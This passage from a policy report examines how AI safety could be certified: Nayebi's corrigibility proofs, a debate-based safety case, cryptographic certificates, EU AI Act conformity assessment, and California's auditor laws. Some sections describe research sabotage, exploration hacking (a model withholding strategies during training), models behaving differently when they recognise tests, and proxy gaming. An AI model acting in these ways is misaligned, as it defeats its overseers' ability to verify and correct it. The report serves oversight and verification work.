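Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the source of the fast check over a limited horizon in the section on impossibility results, builds the safety condition into the agent's goals. The agent has five objectives: to defer to people, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, limit its impact and do its task. Their weights are so far apart that no success at the task can outweigh a loss in the safety objectives. Nayebi proves that such an agent accepts shutdown in a simple model of the decision. The paper also bounds the probability of a violation over longer interactions, even if the agent has learned each objective slightly wrong and plans imperfectly.

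A certifying body would have to check the assumption that a real model has these objectives, with errors no larger than the proof allows. Nobody can currently read a large language model's objectives from its weights, and measuring the errors from its behaviour brings back the problems of sampling.

### A safety case built on debate

The UK AI Security Institute has tried to set out a complete argument that a particular system is aligned enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own research. The danger they consider is that the agent sabotages this research, for example by producing false results. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It returns something like a research paper, and the company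 then resets the data centre.

People may be unable to judge such work directly, so the company trains the agent through debate. In the version Buhl and colleagues have in mind, one copy of the model, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another copy, the estimator, estimates the probability of each claim. The debate follows one line of argument to a claim simple enough for a person, or a model that imitates human judgement, to decide. The rewards are meant to make honesty the best strategy for both copies.

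The safety case has four main claims, and only some of the support for them is mathematical.

| Claim | Proposed support | What a certifying body would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought both copies close to their best strategies | A proof that good strategies exist within realistic computing limits; signs that training has levelled off | Whether the model held back strategies during training |
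| At their best strategies, the copies give wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time | A proof that the short debate reaches nearly the same verdict as a complete one | Whether human judgements are reliable and small errors stay small |
| The error rate stays below a limit, ε, during use | Continued training on the agent's actual work | Whether retraining is frequent enough and correctly set up |
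| An error rate of ε cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome | Limits on what the agent can reach or change | How few bad actions could cause serious harm |

The central theorem concerns the second claim. A complete debate would explore every argument and counterargument and ask a judge about each, which would take far too much work. Buhl and colleagues assume that a complete debate would usually reach the truth, and they want a proof that the short version gives nearly the same result. Earlier forms of debate failed to do this because a dishonest debater could force a draw with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues believed that their new protocol avoided this problem, but its proof was still unpublished when the sketch appeared in May 2025.

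The protocol also needs stability, meaning that slightly different probabilities for the small claims must not change the overall conclusion. Suppose an argument needs 100 independent claims to be true. If each has a probability of 99.9 per cent, the conclusion is about 90 per cent likely, but at 99 per cent each, it is only 37 per cent likely. An estimator could easily confuse 99.9 per cent with 99 per cent. The protocol gives no answer to unstable questions, so instability makes it less useful but not less safe.

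The largest gap is in the first claim. A model could deliberately avoid a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it, which is known as exploration hacking. The theorem does not apply in that case because the model never reaches its best strategy. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking. They suggest, among other things, freezing the prover, continuing to train the estimator against it and checking whether the prover's reward drops. They expect any solution to need new white-box methods.

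Even with all of this in place, an agent that takes 10,000 actions between resets would make about ten errors if ε is one in 1,000. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error is as harmful as possible and that the errors may be part of a plan, so the setting is safe only if serious harm would take clearly more than ten bad actions. If two were enough to cause serious harm, the certificate would need a much lower ε or a more restricted data centre. A halt order could provide part of this restriction by limiting how long the agent can keep acting after someone notices a problem, but it would not support the claims about honesty.

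Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet. A certifying body can still use the sketch as a list of what to ask for. The table shows how much besides the theorem has to hold before one can conclude that the agent is honest, which matters because the theorem could easily be presented as sufficient proof.

### Certificates that hide the evidence

Developers may refuse to give a certifying body their weights or internal records. They can use cryptography to prove that a stated condition holds without showing the data behind it. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an AI agent attach such a proof to an action before anyone carries it out. By contrast, a digital signature shows only who sent a request, and a log only records an action after it happens.

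The method turns a rule into arithmetic in which 0 means "true" and any positive number means "false". "*a* equals *b*" becomes (*a* − *b*)², which is 0 only if the two are equal. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only if all of them are 0. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is 0 if any factor is 0.

Suppose an agent may pay an invoice only if the amount matches the order and is either within a limit or approved by a manager. Let *a* be the invoice amount and *b* the order amount. Let *r* be 0 if the invoice amount is within the limit and 1 otherwise, and let *m* be 1 if a manager has approved it and 0 otherwise. The payment follows the rule exactly when (*a* − *b*)² + *r*(*m* − 1)² equals 0. For a matching invoice over the limit, the expression is 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 without approval, which breaks the rule, and 0 with approval.

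For longer rules and calculations, the same translation produces polynomials, and a checker can test a claim about them without repeating the work. Two different polynomials of degree one million or less agree at no more than a million points. If the checker compares them at a point chosen at random from 10<sup>30</sup> possibilities, a false claim that they are equal has almost no chance of passing. A zero-knowledge version convinces the checker that the condition holds without revealing anything else about the private data.

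For the halt order, each output could carry a proof that the gate had received a permission no more than 30 seconds earlier, without revealing which research job it belonged to. The developer of a secret model could publish a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that no one could feasibly match to different weights, and then prove that the weights with this fingerprint passed an agreed check. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the check, which is a serious obstacle for the largest models.

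Gabbay stresses that a certificate does not show that the rule was right. It also does not show that the recorded inputs are true, since the gate's clock could be wrong. If the agreed check is a behavioural test that the model recognises, the cryptography proves only that the model passed it.

### Whether a specification can capture harm

The main objection to all these proposals is that people care about harm in the real world, while a proof is about symbols. Suppose a regulator wants a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. The regulator could require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but someone would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well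 until a capable system starts to optimise for that measure. The system could then reduce complaints by discouraging people from complaining.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept these difficulties but reply that any method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world and some idea of what the system should do. With a world model, those beliefs are at least written down, where others can challenge them. This is a fair answer to someone who prefers testing. It is less reassuring for certification, because the public may read "proved safe" as a much stronger claim than "passed our tests", even if both rest on the same doubtful assumption.

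They also reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. Over 10,000 steps, this is 99 per cent if ε is one in a million and 37 per cent if ε is one in 10,000. The formula is sound, but someone has to estimate ε, usually by comparing the model's predictions with events. The certificate would then depend on sampling again, which is harder here because a powerful AI system may change the world it operates in.

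People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold in every case. A short list may omit something a person actually does. But if the list is very long, almost any action by the AI system could lead to harm through someone's reaction, so no useful system would pass.

Dalrymple and colleagues' boldest reply is that an AI system able to carry out a complicated plan for taking control would itself need accurate predictions, so accurate world models must be possible. But people might not be able to read such a model, because it might exist only in the AI system's weights, where a certifying body could not audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and readability may conflict.

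Even if the mathematics works, someone still has to decide whose idea of harm to use. Dalrymple and colleagues want public deliberation to set the acceptable risks, and ARIA has funded work on how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* adds that the process should be outside the control of any technology company or single country.

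The objection is weakest for narrow requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues list several that need little modelling of the world, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, chips with a remote off switch, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Each could support a certificate fairly soon. But biologists would still have to decide which sequences the synthesiser must refuse, and the proof would not cover any dangerous sequence they left out.

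## The EU AI Act: standards, certifying bodies and their supervisors

The European Union has a certification regime for AI in law, although much of it does not yet operate. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, and standards bodies turn those requirements into technical criteria. The provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) or an outside body then checks the system against those criteria. This check is called a conformity assessment. If the system passes, the provider signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and may sell the system throughout the Union.

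High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts, where a failure could endanger people. The second is AI for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and migration.

### From Article 15 to a technical check

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout its life, but the European Commission's online edition of the article gives no figure for any of the three. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must withstand attempts by outsiders to manipulate it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets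 both duties as resilience against disruptions to performance. These duties are a poor fit for an agent that behaves well in tests and differently afterwards, because no fault has occurred and nobody has attacked it.

Suppose a company sells airports software that looks for lost passengers in camera footage. In the company's tests, the software finds 97 per cent of the people it should find and wrongly flags one passer-by in 1,000. At an airport with 100,000 passengers a day, that means about 100 false alarms daily. Article 15 doesn't specify which measure matters more or what score is good enough.

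A harmonised standard is meant to fill this gap. The European Commission asks two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write one, and their joint AI committee drafts it with experts from industry, academia and civil society. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but do not draft the standard. Once the standard is published, the Commission checks whether it reflects the Act and, if so, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

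That citation brings a presumption of conformity. Under Article 40, a system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the law, but only for the requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove its case. If suitable standards are missing, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", which have the same effect.

For the airport software, a standard could specify how to choose the test footage, how much to vary the lighting, and how to report false alarms. It could still leave the pass mark to the provider, who would have to justify it from a risk assessment. Conformity would then mean that the software had reached a level the provider chose by an approved method. Two companies could meet the same standard with quite different error rates, and a failure rate set by a public authority would prevent this.

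Only one of the main standards was ready by July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg's government. The table combines that list with later entries from the German standards body DIN, including *AI trustworthiness framework* and *AI Risk Management* (2026).

| Subject | Number | Latest recorded stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers' quality management | EN 18286 | Published |
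| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, open to public comment in Germany until 11 November |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Draft |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 (planned) | German project opened on 4 August |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, published in English in June |

None of the public descriptions of these standards mentions a numerical threshold for accuracy or robustness. EN 18286 covers how a company manages its work, so a threshold wouldn't belong there. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in an EU-funded catalogue of standards, describes the accuracy draft as requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. One error rate could hardly suit both airport cameras and exam marking. The cybersecurity draft comes closer to a formal condition. DIN says it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protective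 measure achieves its goal, and an assessor might be able to apply these without a numerical threshold.

The draft standards are late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. In 2025, a single project covered both accuracy and robustness. The German project for a separate robustness standard opened two days after the legal requirement it was meant to support had been due to apply.

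*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons are the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. A type of system already on the market by the relevant date generally needs no assessment until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider therefore has some reason to release early and change little, or at least to argue that its changes are not significant.

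### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Most Annex III providers assess their own compliance. A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants, for example, follows the procedure in Annex VI. It checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the tool as documented. No outsider has to see the evidence before the tool goes on sale, though an authority can demand it later.

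Self-assessment is normal in EU product law, and the provider usually knows the system best. Self-assessment works reasonably well where faults become apparent in use. But a rejected job applicant may never learn that the software ranked suitable people too low, so complaints are a weak substitute for checking the software before use.

Biometric systems are the exception within Annex III. If the airport software's provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, it may choose self-assessment. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. The delay in the standards therefore increases the need for notified bodies. If the buyer is a police or immigration authority, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For AI in regulated products, the route depends on the existing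 product law. A manufacturer that could already self-assess by following harmonised standards keeps that option if it also applies standards or common specifications covering the AI requirements.

A notified body reviews the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and can get access to the data used for training and testing. Under Annex VII, it can ask for more tests and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can examine the trained model itself, including its weights, only on a reasoned request and after exhausting every other reasonable means of checking. This restriction is defensible for the airport software, whose errors show up in its outputs, but it would be a poor rule for finding out whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested.

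If the system passes, the body issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for an Annex III system. A change that could affect compliance needs new approval, but the provider of a system that keeps learning can have some changes approved in advance.

### What BSI sells before it is a notified body

Certifiers have started selling AI assessments before the legal scheme is running. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body and a large commercial certifier, launched three AI assurance schemes on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes what each customer receives.

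The first is a pilot for high-risk biometric systems. BSI follows the Annex VII procedure and gives successful customers documents modelled on the official ones. But BSI is still working towards designation as a notified body, so for now the service only helps a company prepare for the official assessment. The airport software's maker could pass the pilot and still have to undergo that assessment later.

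In the second scheme, BSI tests a finished application built on a large language model, such as a chatbot that answers questions using a company's files. It can measure whether answers are correct, relevant and consistent with the source material. This approach is sensible because the company's own data, instructions and safeguards affect what users see. The customer receives results and suggestions for improvement, so the scheme is closer to an audit than to certification.

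The third scheme does end in a certificate, along with a BSI "Mark of Trust". BSI examines how a developer identifies and controls the risks of a particular product, using a US government framework and an international standard on AI risk. The certificate concerns this risk management and does not replace the legal assessment. It therefore does not establish that the product is safe or that it satisfies the AI Act, although a customer who sees the mark might assume either.

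A body that later becomes notified will also have to be careful about which services it sells. Article 31 forbids notified bodies from activities that might compromise their independence, particularly consultancy. A trial assessment that only identifies faults is easy to defend, but a firm that also advised the customer on how to repair them would later be judging its own advice.

### What the most capable general-purpose models owe

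The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. Article 55 places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. These providers must evaluate their models using standardised and up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft and attack. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

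No notified body certifies these models, so a company can release one of the world's most capable models without a certificate for the model itself, even though airport software may need one. Article 55 also sets no result that the models must achieve. Instead, the Commission's AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

A provider can show that it meets its duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The European Union confirmed in the Digital Omnibus that following the code does not bring a presumption of conformity, so the code gives a provider less legal protection than a harmonised standard would.

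The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. One is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code's list of possible causes includes misalignment with human intent or values, deception, resistance to having goals changed, and power-seeking. This is the closest the EU regime comes to requiring evidence about alignment. A tested halt order would count as evidence about whether people can shut a model down, but not about these causes.

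For each risk, the signatory defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and decides in advance which it would accept. It then evaluates the model, applies safeguards and sends the AI Office a report by the time of release. The signatory therefore writes much of its own specification. The AI Office can object to a tier that is too permissive, but it has no published limit to compare the tier with.

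Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or they searched early for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. Signatories must give evaluators adequate access, which may include a version of the model with fewer safeguards. Unlike notified bodies, these evaluators need no designation from any authority. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that outside evaluators with their usual access can only partly check what Article 55 presumes.

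The Act's rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models both apply when a provider builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment and entrusts it to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf even though the provider pays it directly. The Digital Omnibus also introduces a coded list of AI technologies, including "Agentic AI", that a certifying body must use when it applies for designation. An authority could therefore designate a body to assess agents in high-risk uses, although there is no standard for deciding whether an agent is aligned.

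### Who checks the certifying bodies

Each member state has a notifying authority, which assesses certifying bodies, designates those that qualify as notified bodies, and monitors them afterwards. Article 28 bars the authority from selling assessments or consultancy, and requires that the people who decide whether to designate an applicant are not those who assessed it. A notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses and of that provider's competitors, employ people who understand the relevant kind of AI, and normally carry liability insurance.

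The notifying authority can leave the assessment and monitoring to the country's national accreditation body. An applicant submits an accreditation certificate "where one exists". If the applicant has none, the authority has to send other evidence of competence to the Commission and the other member states, which have two months to object instead of two weeks.

Biometric Update reports that in March 2026 the Dutch Accreditation Council accredited DEKRA, a German testing company, to assess the same kinds of biometric system as BSI's pilot. By October, DEKRA had not announced its designation as a notified body, which it needs before it can issue the legal certificate.

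National accreditors have no higher accreditor above them, so they examine one another. Under a 2008 EU regulation, their association, European co-operation for Accreditation, sends a team from other countries to study an accreditor's files and watch its assessors at work. This peer evaluation normally happens every four years. The evaluators understand the job, which a court or minister might not. But every accreditor that judges its peers will later be judged by them, and they may all overlook the same problems in a technology none of them has assessed before.

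The law presumes compliance at each level. A system that meets harmonised standards is presumed to meet the Act. Under Article 32, a certifying body that meets the standards for such bodies is presumed to meet the requirements of Article 31. An accreditor that passes its peer evaluation is presumed to meet the 2008 regulation. These presumptions save work, and authorities can challenge them. But nobody higher up the chain routinely retests AI systems, so a mistake in a standard could pass through every level even if everyone follows the rules.

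Certificates for how companies manage AI follow a separate chain. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's policies, responsibilities and records. Certifiers audit companies against it, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006 builds on an older standard for all certifiers of management systems and adds rules for AI, such as what auditors must know and how much time an audit needs. An accreditor can assess a certifier against both ISO/IEC 42006 and the older standard.

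These audits cover procedures, not how well a model works. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not satisfy the AI Act. The European Commission explains that the standard's goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system the Act requires, so the Commission requested the standard that became EN 18286.

### How a similar chain missed the PIP fraud

EU medical device law has used notified bodies since the 1990s. Its worst failure involved breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which had approval to use a medical-grade silicone gel but filled many implants with a cheaper industrial one. Several hundred thousand women around the world received PIP implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

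PIP's notified body was the German company TÜV Rheinland. It assessed PIP's quality management system and the implant's design documents, which specified the approved gel. It made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced, but never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that staff hid the evidence before inspectors came. The documented design may well have met the requirements, but the implants PIP sold did not match it.

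A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison. TÜV Rheinland's liability to the women was much harder to settle. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law then in force did not generally require a notified body to make surprise inspections, test devices or read business records, but that a body had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left compensation to national law.

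National courts then reached different results, so women with the same implants, certified by the same company, had different prospects depending on where they sued. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but in 2020 it accepted in another PIP case that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

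The EU changed how notified bodies are supervised before most of these rulings. From 2013, experts from the Commission and other member states joined national authorities in assessing them, which made it harder for one lenient country to authorise a weak certifier. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires notified bodies to audit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and to test sample devices. For the riskiest devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of material bought matches the quantity of devices made, a check PIP would have struggled to pass.

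Few certifiers had qualified under the new rules by the time the regulation applied, and manufacturers faced long queues. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028 to avoid shortages. In May 2026 the Commission set uniform procedures for certifiers' assessments, which the lawyer Fabien Roy describes as an attempt to give manufacturers more certainty.

The AI Act adopted only some of this supervision. Annex VII requires periodic audits and gives notified bodies access to a provider's premises, but does not require surprise visits. An AI provider could do what PIP did by submitting one model for assessment and selling another. Comparing a fingerprint of the approved weights with one of the weights in use would expose the switch, with less work than checking a factory's silicone stocks. A surprise visit would help less with a model that recognises tests, because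 the model on sale would be the one that passed, and the company may not have hidden anything.

### Numerical limits in China and test reports in Singapore

Verification is a weak point outside Europe too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed 24 countries and found that most had made more progress in setting up institutions than in verification and compliance.

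China does use numerical limits. Providers of public chatbots there must register with the authorities and submit a safety assessment, which they can carry out themselves or commission from an outside body. A technical document from 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, required assessors to ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of its answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

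These are formal conditions of the kind Article 15 lacks, but they are less exact than they look. A model with a true rate of 89 per cent would pass a 1,000-question test about one time in six, because the rule included no margin for chance. Assessors also had to judge each answer against a list of 31 risks, many political, such as undermining national unity. The test therefore measured conformity with the state's content rules and gave little evidence of whether the model pursued the user's aims.

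Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework and software toolkit, in 2022. A company runs technical tests, such as tests of robustness and fairness, and answers questions about its procedures. It gets a report without an official pass or fail, so customers have to decide whether the results are good enough. Seth and Sankarapu consider AI Verify the best match between claims and evidence among the regimes they compare, though not for claims that a model has no hidden objectives.

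## California's law on independent verification organizations

In September 2026, California became the first US state to regulate who may audit AI systems, although it does not generally require AI developers to undergo audits. One of its two new laws, SB 813, creates independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the state designates as qualified to assess AI systems. An early version of the bill would have had private bodies certify AI models, but the final law does not provide for such certification.

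### Private regulators that compete

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets". A government would decide which outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. Each regulator would design its own methods, and could lose its licence if it failed to achieve the outcomes.

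The government might require that agents stop late on no more than one in 1,000 halt orders. One private regulator might inspect the gate's code, while another might send surprise halt orders. Companies would favour whichever method met the target most cheaply, and the government would not have to know in advance which method to choose. Hadfield and Clark argued that legislators lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies regulating themselves do not answer to the public. A licensed private regulator might have that knowledge and also be accountable.

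The non-profit Fathom, led by Andrew Freedman, sponsored SB 813 and promotes a similar model. In Fathom's version, developers who opt in receive some protection from lawsuits. The policy analyst Keller Scholl points out in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that this version omits a power private regulators would have under Hadfield and Clark's proposal: they could penalise a company without dropping it as a client and so losing its fees.

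### How SB 813 stopped certifying models

By March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 proposed "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", private bodies that the state's attorney general would designate. Each applicant would submit a plan for auditing developers and reducing dangers such as cyberattacks and models that escape control. The attorney general could accept or reject the plan but not change it.

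Certification would have given developers an affirmative defence. If a certified model injured someone, the developer could have defeated a resulting claim by showing that the certificate was in force at the time, even if the developer had been negligent. The defence would not have covered intentional misconduct.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that April, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical company that buys certified driving software, notices serious safety faults and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian, whose family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable. The company would even have a reason not to look for faults, because knowing about them could make its misconduct look intentional. The analysis also warned that certifiers competing for clients might lower their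 standards. Fathom itself hoped to become a certifier, and estimated that only a handful of organisations would qualify.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but the injured person could overturn this with evidence. The presumption protected only developers, so the pedestrian's family could have sued the car company in the usual way.

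The bill changed again in 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a July version that would have created a state commission to write two tiers of standards. Minimum standards would cover compliance with state law, and advanced standards would identify systems that substantially exceeded its requirements. The advanced standards had to contain "objective and clearly defined criteria", including criteria for judging whether a system's level of risk was appropriate. This version was the most likely to produce formal conditions. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to judge standards for every industry. The final law has neither the commission nor the two tiers.

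| Version | Who designates the checkers | What the checkers do | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Certify that developers take heightened care | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| After the April 2025 hearing | Attorney general | Certify particular models and applications | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| July 2026 | State agency, using a commission's criteria | Assess systems against advanced safety standards | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |
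| Signed on 9 September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Assess risks with methods they propose themselves | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |

A late amendment also changed what an audit covers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's successive texts, shows that an earlier version defined a "covered AI audit" as a check of whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final law defines it as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Because this condition is procedural, a company could pass even if its agent often stops late.

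If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can present its audit as evidence of care, and the injured person can argue that the auditor asked the wrong questions. The rule may change little, as the Consumer Attorneys of California had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards.

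### What the law asks of a verification organization

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency must publish requirements for applicants and criteria for designating them. An applicant must submit evidence of its qualifications, information showing how it meets the criteria, and any documents the agency needs to check the application. It must also list the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use.

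The law sets no formal condition that an AI system must meet, because applicants propose their own metrics. Suppose two applicants plan to assess whether companies can halt their agents. One proposes to halt a company's agents 4,603 times at random moments, with a limit of one late stop in 1,000. The other proposes to read the company's halt procedure and interview its staff. If the agency designated both, a company could hire the second and truthfully tell customers that a state-designated organisation had assessed its ability to halt agents.

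The agency could prevent this by setting demanding criteria, and the law requires it to consider existing standards when it writes them. But the criteria concern the organisation's competence and independence, and the agency does not have to set a pass mark for any AI system. Designation therefore accredits organisations without establishing a certificate for AI systems. The agency must also state on its website that publishing the criteria does not endorse any AI system.

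The agency has to consider whether an IVO is independent of the company it assesses, meaning that the company does not control it and that it does not rely on the company for operations or management. The company may pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result, which rules out a bonus for a favourable report. This rule does not stop the company from hiring a more lenient IVO the following year. A later section examines experimental evidence on how payment affects auditors.

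The agency's procedures for suspending or removing an IVO must cover six problems:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- serious misstatements in applications, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest
- inadequate records
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

The last of these matters because an IVO may hold a developer's secrets. The 2025 bill had two further grounds: a certified model had caused significant harm, or new technology had made the certifier's methods obsolete. It also ended each designation after three years. The final law omits these grounds and the three-year limit, although the agency could treat outdated tests as a sign of incompetence.

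Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report summarises its standards and methods, and describes changes in its application details and in any governance policies or funding that bear on its independence. An IVO may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The report does not have to include any findings about AI systems, so legislators may not learn from it how many systems did badly.

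The agency oversees the IVOs, but the law does not require it to inspect their work or repeat any of their tests. By contrast, the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies inspects the firms it supervises. To carry out a comparable check, the agency would examine a sample of each IVO's assessments and rerun some of the tests.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says the framework takes effect on 1 January and is voluntary, so no developer has to hire an independent verification organization.

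### The auditor register and its deadlines

The second law, AB 1405, applies to anyone who conducts covered AI audits, whether or not the state has designated them as an IVO. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit after the start of 2029 without joining a public register. The public can report misconduct by registered auditors. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

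According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, auditors register by submitting their contact details, qualifications, services and operating procedures. Registration does not show that an auditor is competent. Auditors must keep audit reports for at least ten years. Each report must state the audit's scope, results and limitations, and how the company should correct any deficiencies. Stating the limitations could help narrow the "expectations gap" that Brundage and colleagues describe.

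Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or audit a company in which they have an interest likely to impair their judgement. They also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at that company for the matter under audit. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so that rule alone would not stop them from accepting one soon after it ends.

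Licensed accountants in good standing can satisfy some of these requirements through their existing professional rules. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate. The board has long experience of professional independence, but it would probably need outside help to judge whether an accountant had tested a neural network properly.

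California decided to register AI auditors before requiring audits. Several bills in the state had proposed compulsory AI audits, but by July 2026 none had passed with that requirement intact. The Assembly committee's analysis attributes this mainly to the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct an audit and by what standards. Business groups had complained that the profession of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", a problem the two laws begin to address.

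They also add to SB 53, a 2025 law that requires the largest developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 relies on companies to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to check those disclosures. They conclude that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

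Governor Gavin Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward on 18 September 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sets a deadline of May 2027 for the IVO rules and December 2027 for the register. Accounts of the new dates conflict, and the Mondaq summary gives both months for the register.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes the requirements and criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
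| Agency opens the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered auditors begins | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

Auditors will therefore have 13 months in which they can register but do not have to.

### The state's proposals of November 2026

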